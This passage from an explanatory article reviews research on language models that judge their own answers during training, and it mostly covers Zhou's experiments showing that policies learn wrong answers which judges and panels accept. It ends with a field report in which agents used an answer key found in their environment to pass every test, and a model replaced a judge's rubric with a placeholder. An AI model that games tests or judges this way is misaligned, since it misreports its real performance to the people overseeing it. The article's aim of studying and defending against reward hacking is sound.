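Those numbers could have come from the judge becoming more lenient, so Zhou also ran the original judge, from before training, on the later answers. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65 percent of the model's early wrong answers and 89 percent of the later ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure rose from 44 to 93 percent. The answers had therefore changed in ways that would have raised the acceptance rate even if the judge had been frozen. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty.

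Zhou then kept the training method and data but used the official answers, instead of the judge, to choose the preferred answer in each pair. The judge's overestimate of accuracy barely changed, and accuracy itself rose by about 3 percentage points. This rules out DPO itself as the cause.

Zhou repeated the experiment five times using Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in both roles, and the effect appeared in only three runs. In those three, the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 while accuracy stayed near 0.24. In the other two, the pass rate didn't rise. The effect was also weaker in Llama 3.1, which judged its own work more strictly from the start.

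### How far the judge can drift from the truth

Zhou's measure of the damage is the pass rate minus the true accuracy. Let a be the accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (the false-positive rate) and M the share of right answers that it rejects (the false-negative rate). The judge accepts

pass rate = a(1 − M) + (1 − a)F,

and subtracting a leaves

gap = (1 − a)F − aM.

Before training, a was 0.209, F was 0.651 and M was about 0.036, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.507. After training, the gap averaged 0.735. At an accuracy of 0.202, a gap that large requires the judge to accept about 93 percent of wrong answers.

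The gap can't exceed 1 − a, since F can't exceed 1 and M can't be negative. No experiment could have violated this bound, which Zhou calls falsifiable, because a judge can't accept more than all the answers. The empirical finding is how close the gap comes to the bound.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
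| 8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B, mathematics, full reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The gap almost disappears where accuracy is high, but a small gap doesn't mean the judge is reliable. In the third row, which comes from a single run, the judge still accepted 54 percent of wrong answers after training, and the gap was small only because the model gave few wrong answers.

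Zhou produced the large gaps artificially, by holding back models that could have done much better. But a model that reasons freely also makes many mistakes if the problems are hard enough. With its reasoning switched on, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved about 30 percent of a set of programming problems and overrated its programs by 0.275 before any training. The models a developer most wants to improve still get many answers wrong, so they have the most room for a gap.

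### Why a panel of judges shares the weakness

Zhou then gave the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to judges that had not been used to train it. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
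| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

The last row shows a panel that accepts an answer only if all three of its judges do. It still let through 55 percent of the wrong answers, hardly fewer than the Llama judge did alone, and the average over three runs was higher, at 65 percent. The model had never trained against Llama or Gemma, so it can't have been exploiting quirks specific to them.

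Agreement between judges may be weak evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90 percent of the plausible ones and 10 percent of the others. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept only 12.5 percent. But because plausibility sways all three, they accept 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5 percent. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, that rises to about 73 percent.

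In general, let s be how plausible a wrong answer looks and qᵢ(s) the chance that judge i accepts it. If every qᵢ rises with s, then

E[q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] × E[q₂(s)] × E[q₃(s)].

The right-hand side is the share that independent judges would let through. In Zhou's data it is 47 percent, while the actual share is 55 percent. Majority voting has the same problem, as does any rule under which an extra "yes" can't turn an acceptance into a rejection. All such rules accept more answers as the answers become more plausible.

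The proof assumes that plausibility is the only thing the judges' verdicts have in common. Real judges also detect different things, and the strict panel rejected far more wrong answers than the model's own judge. But this advantage shrank when Zhou trained a policy on the panel's verdict. The share of wrong answers accepted by the panel rose from 41 to 73 percent, and the share accepted by a larger judge outside the panel rose from 56 to 85 percent, while accuracy didn't change.

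### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself, and to reject the answer if unsure, reduced the false-positive rate only to 0.719. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept only a match. With the model's answer visible throughout, the false-positive rate fell to 0.012 on the 128-problem sample. When Zhou hid the model's answer until the judge had finished, the rate was about the same on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97 percent of correct answers.

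A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 0.07. Under the earlier instruction, the false-positive rate was 0.719, about ten times that limit, so the displayed answer must have been influencing the judge's supposedly independent solution.

Wahi (2026) reports a similar observation in an industry field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, after six rounds of rewriting the instructions of a judge that rated code. The rewrites soon stopped helping, and the only reliable improvement came from fixing the order in which the judge produced its output.

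Answering first also prevented the exploitation when it was used as a training signal. In three runs with this reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

The judge in these tests had a large advantage over the policy. Both came from the same model, but the judge solved 93 percent of the problems when it worked on them itself, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20 percent. In the Gemma runs, the answer-first judge could write up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256, so the order of the steps wasn't the only difference between the two judges.

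Without that advantage, the remedy is much less useful. A judge that solves 30 percent of the problems could accept up to 70 percent of wrong answers if it shared the policy's mistakes. It would also reject about 70 percent of right answers, including any solution that the policy had found and the judge hadn't. In Zhou's programming tests, a judge picked one of 16 programs for each problem. Committing to a solution first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 0.378 to 0.227, but increased a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's from 0.588 to 0.637. These results fit the conclusion of Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models that a model's skill as a judge closely follows its own ability to reason.

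The method also needs an answer that a program can match, which an essay doesn't have. Dash and colleagues' checklists partly substitute for one, since they set the criteria for success before any answer is written. Given the true requirements as a checklist, a 20-billion-parameter judge recognised 87 percent of the requirements that an answer had met. When asked for one verdict on the whole answer, it recognised only 48 percent of fully correct answers. With the checklist, however, it also passed 28 percent of the requirements that an answer had failed, so a checklist alone still leaves many errors for a policy to exploit.

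### Where one model has done both jobs well

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes mathematical proofs and checks them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. If the verifier gave a proof s′ and the mathematicians gave it s, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|. The verifier could therefore get the full reward for correctly giving a proof a low score, even if it invented the errors it reported. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second checker, also on expert scores, to judge whether the reported errors were real. Adding this checker's verdict to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the same checker, from 0.85 to 0.96.

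The model that writes the proofs started as a copy of the verifier. At first it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers then asked it for a proof and an assessment of that proof, and had the verifier grade both:

reward = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment) × (quality of the self-assessment).

The model gains nothing by claiming that a proof is correct unless the verifier agrees. It scores 0 for presenting a hopeless proof as perfect, 0.24 for admitting honestly and with good arguments that the same proof fails, and 1 for a correct proof that it recognises as correct.

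The finished model used one set of weights to both write and verify proofs. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. During training, though, a separate verifier supplied the reward to the model writing the proofs, and the researchers merged the two skills between rounds.

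In the last two rounds, no person labelled the new proofs. The system checked each proof many times and used further checks to confirm any errors it found. A proof got full marks only if no check turned up a confirmed error. If each check had a 10 percent chance of finding a subtle flaw, 64 independent checks would all miss it only about 0.1 percent of the time. But a flaw that the verifier can't detect would pass any number of checks. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, which suggests that such flaws weren't common in the proofs they sampled. Of the systems described here, this one went furthest without new labels from outside, although expert labels had shaped its verifier.

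*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to answer with a reward from a program that compares each answer with the known solution, and the model's judgment of its own answers plays no part in that reward. It then uses the same results to create judging exercises, where the model has to say whether an answer is right, pick the better of two, or repair a wrong one. This resembles Cooper, which used an answer checker to train a separate reward model, but in SPARK the judge and the policy share weights.

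A 7-billion-parameter SPARK model averaged 58.8 percent on seven sets of mathematics problems that include images, up from 49.1 percent before training. At test time it checked its own answers and revised those it judged wrong. A model trained only with rewards for correct answers reached 56.6 percent with the same self-checking. Self-checking lowered the untrained model's average from 49.1 to 39.9 percent because the model so often misjudged its own answers.

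Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, uses its own judgments as a reward in training. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model ranks its answers to open-ended requests, such as creative writing, by comparing them in pairs against written rubrics. Some of the rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. The model first learned to judge from preference data, and during reinforcement learning it continued to train as a judge on its latest answers to tasks with checkable results.

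Moonshot assumes that a judge kept accurate on mathematics and code will also continue to judge essays well. SPARK provides some support for this. All its judging exercises were mathematical, but its score on a general test of judging answers about images rose from 47.7 to 62.7 percent. Its score on a general text test rose by only 3.5 points. The Kimi K2 report credits the whole loop with better writing and reasoning, but this doesn't show how much the checkable tasks contributed or whether the model found ways to write essays that its judge overrates.

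### What keeps the judgments accurate

Dash and colleagues come closest to comparing the possible protections on one policy. To remedy the always-yes collapse, they kept the shared weights but changed the training in three ways. The model practised judging examples with known labels. It also practised judging its own recent answers, labelled by its own repeated votes where these were clear. Finally, a penalty discouraged "yes" votes on answers that had failed at least one item.

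| Source of the reward | Training steps | Accuracy on IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without the remedy | 400 | 55.1% |
| A frozen copy of the model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with the remedy | 100 | 77.0% |
| A separate 20B model | 500 | 84.2% |
| A separate 120B model | 500 | 85.0% |
| A program that checks the true requirements | 500 | 88.9% |

The runs differ in length, so small differences between rows mean little. When the frozen copy was the judge, separate weights apparently prevented the collapse, but the policy learned nothing from a judge no better than itself. The remedy did better with shared weights, and every version Dash and colleagues describe included the labelled examples. With only those examples and the penalty, accuracy reached at most 75.6 percent, and practice on recent answers and extra votes added the rest. The stronger separate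 judges did much better still, but they brought in knowledge that the policy lacked, so their advantage can't be credited to separation.

Giving the judge separate weights from the policy stops the judge from becoming lenient, but the policy can still find answers that the judge overrates, as policies did with Wang's frozen judges. Having the judge answer the task independently works very well against that problem, provided that the judge can solve the task and a program can compare the answers.

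All the systems that improved had information from outside the model at some point, from human rankings, expert scores or known solutions. Most of them changed several things at once, so the best evidence that this information matters comes from Zhou's control experiment, which kept the model, data and training method the same. Replacing the judge's verdicts with the official answers stopped the inflation. Yuan and colleagues' model provides the least support for continual checks, because it improved with human judgments only at the start. But it had only two rounds in which to go wrong, and it made little progress in mathematics, where mistakes are easiest to prove.

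An outside check can fail too. Wahi's report covers months of production work, mainly on contracts and legal compliance, in which models from a single family acted, judged and rewrote one another's instructions. Some agents found the answer key in their working environment and passed every test, although their true success rate was 68 percent. In another case, a faulty label led the system to delete correct compliance rules. In a third, a model replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the scoring program recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 for everything. These default ratings happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

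Wahi responded by running the agents where they couldn't reach the answers, and by letting fixed mechanical checks overrule the judge but never the reverse. The new system also includes test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.
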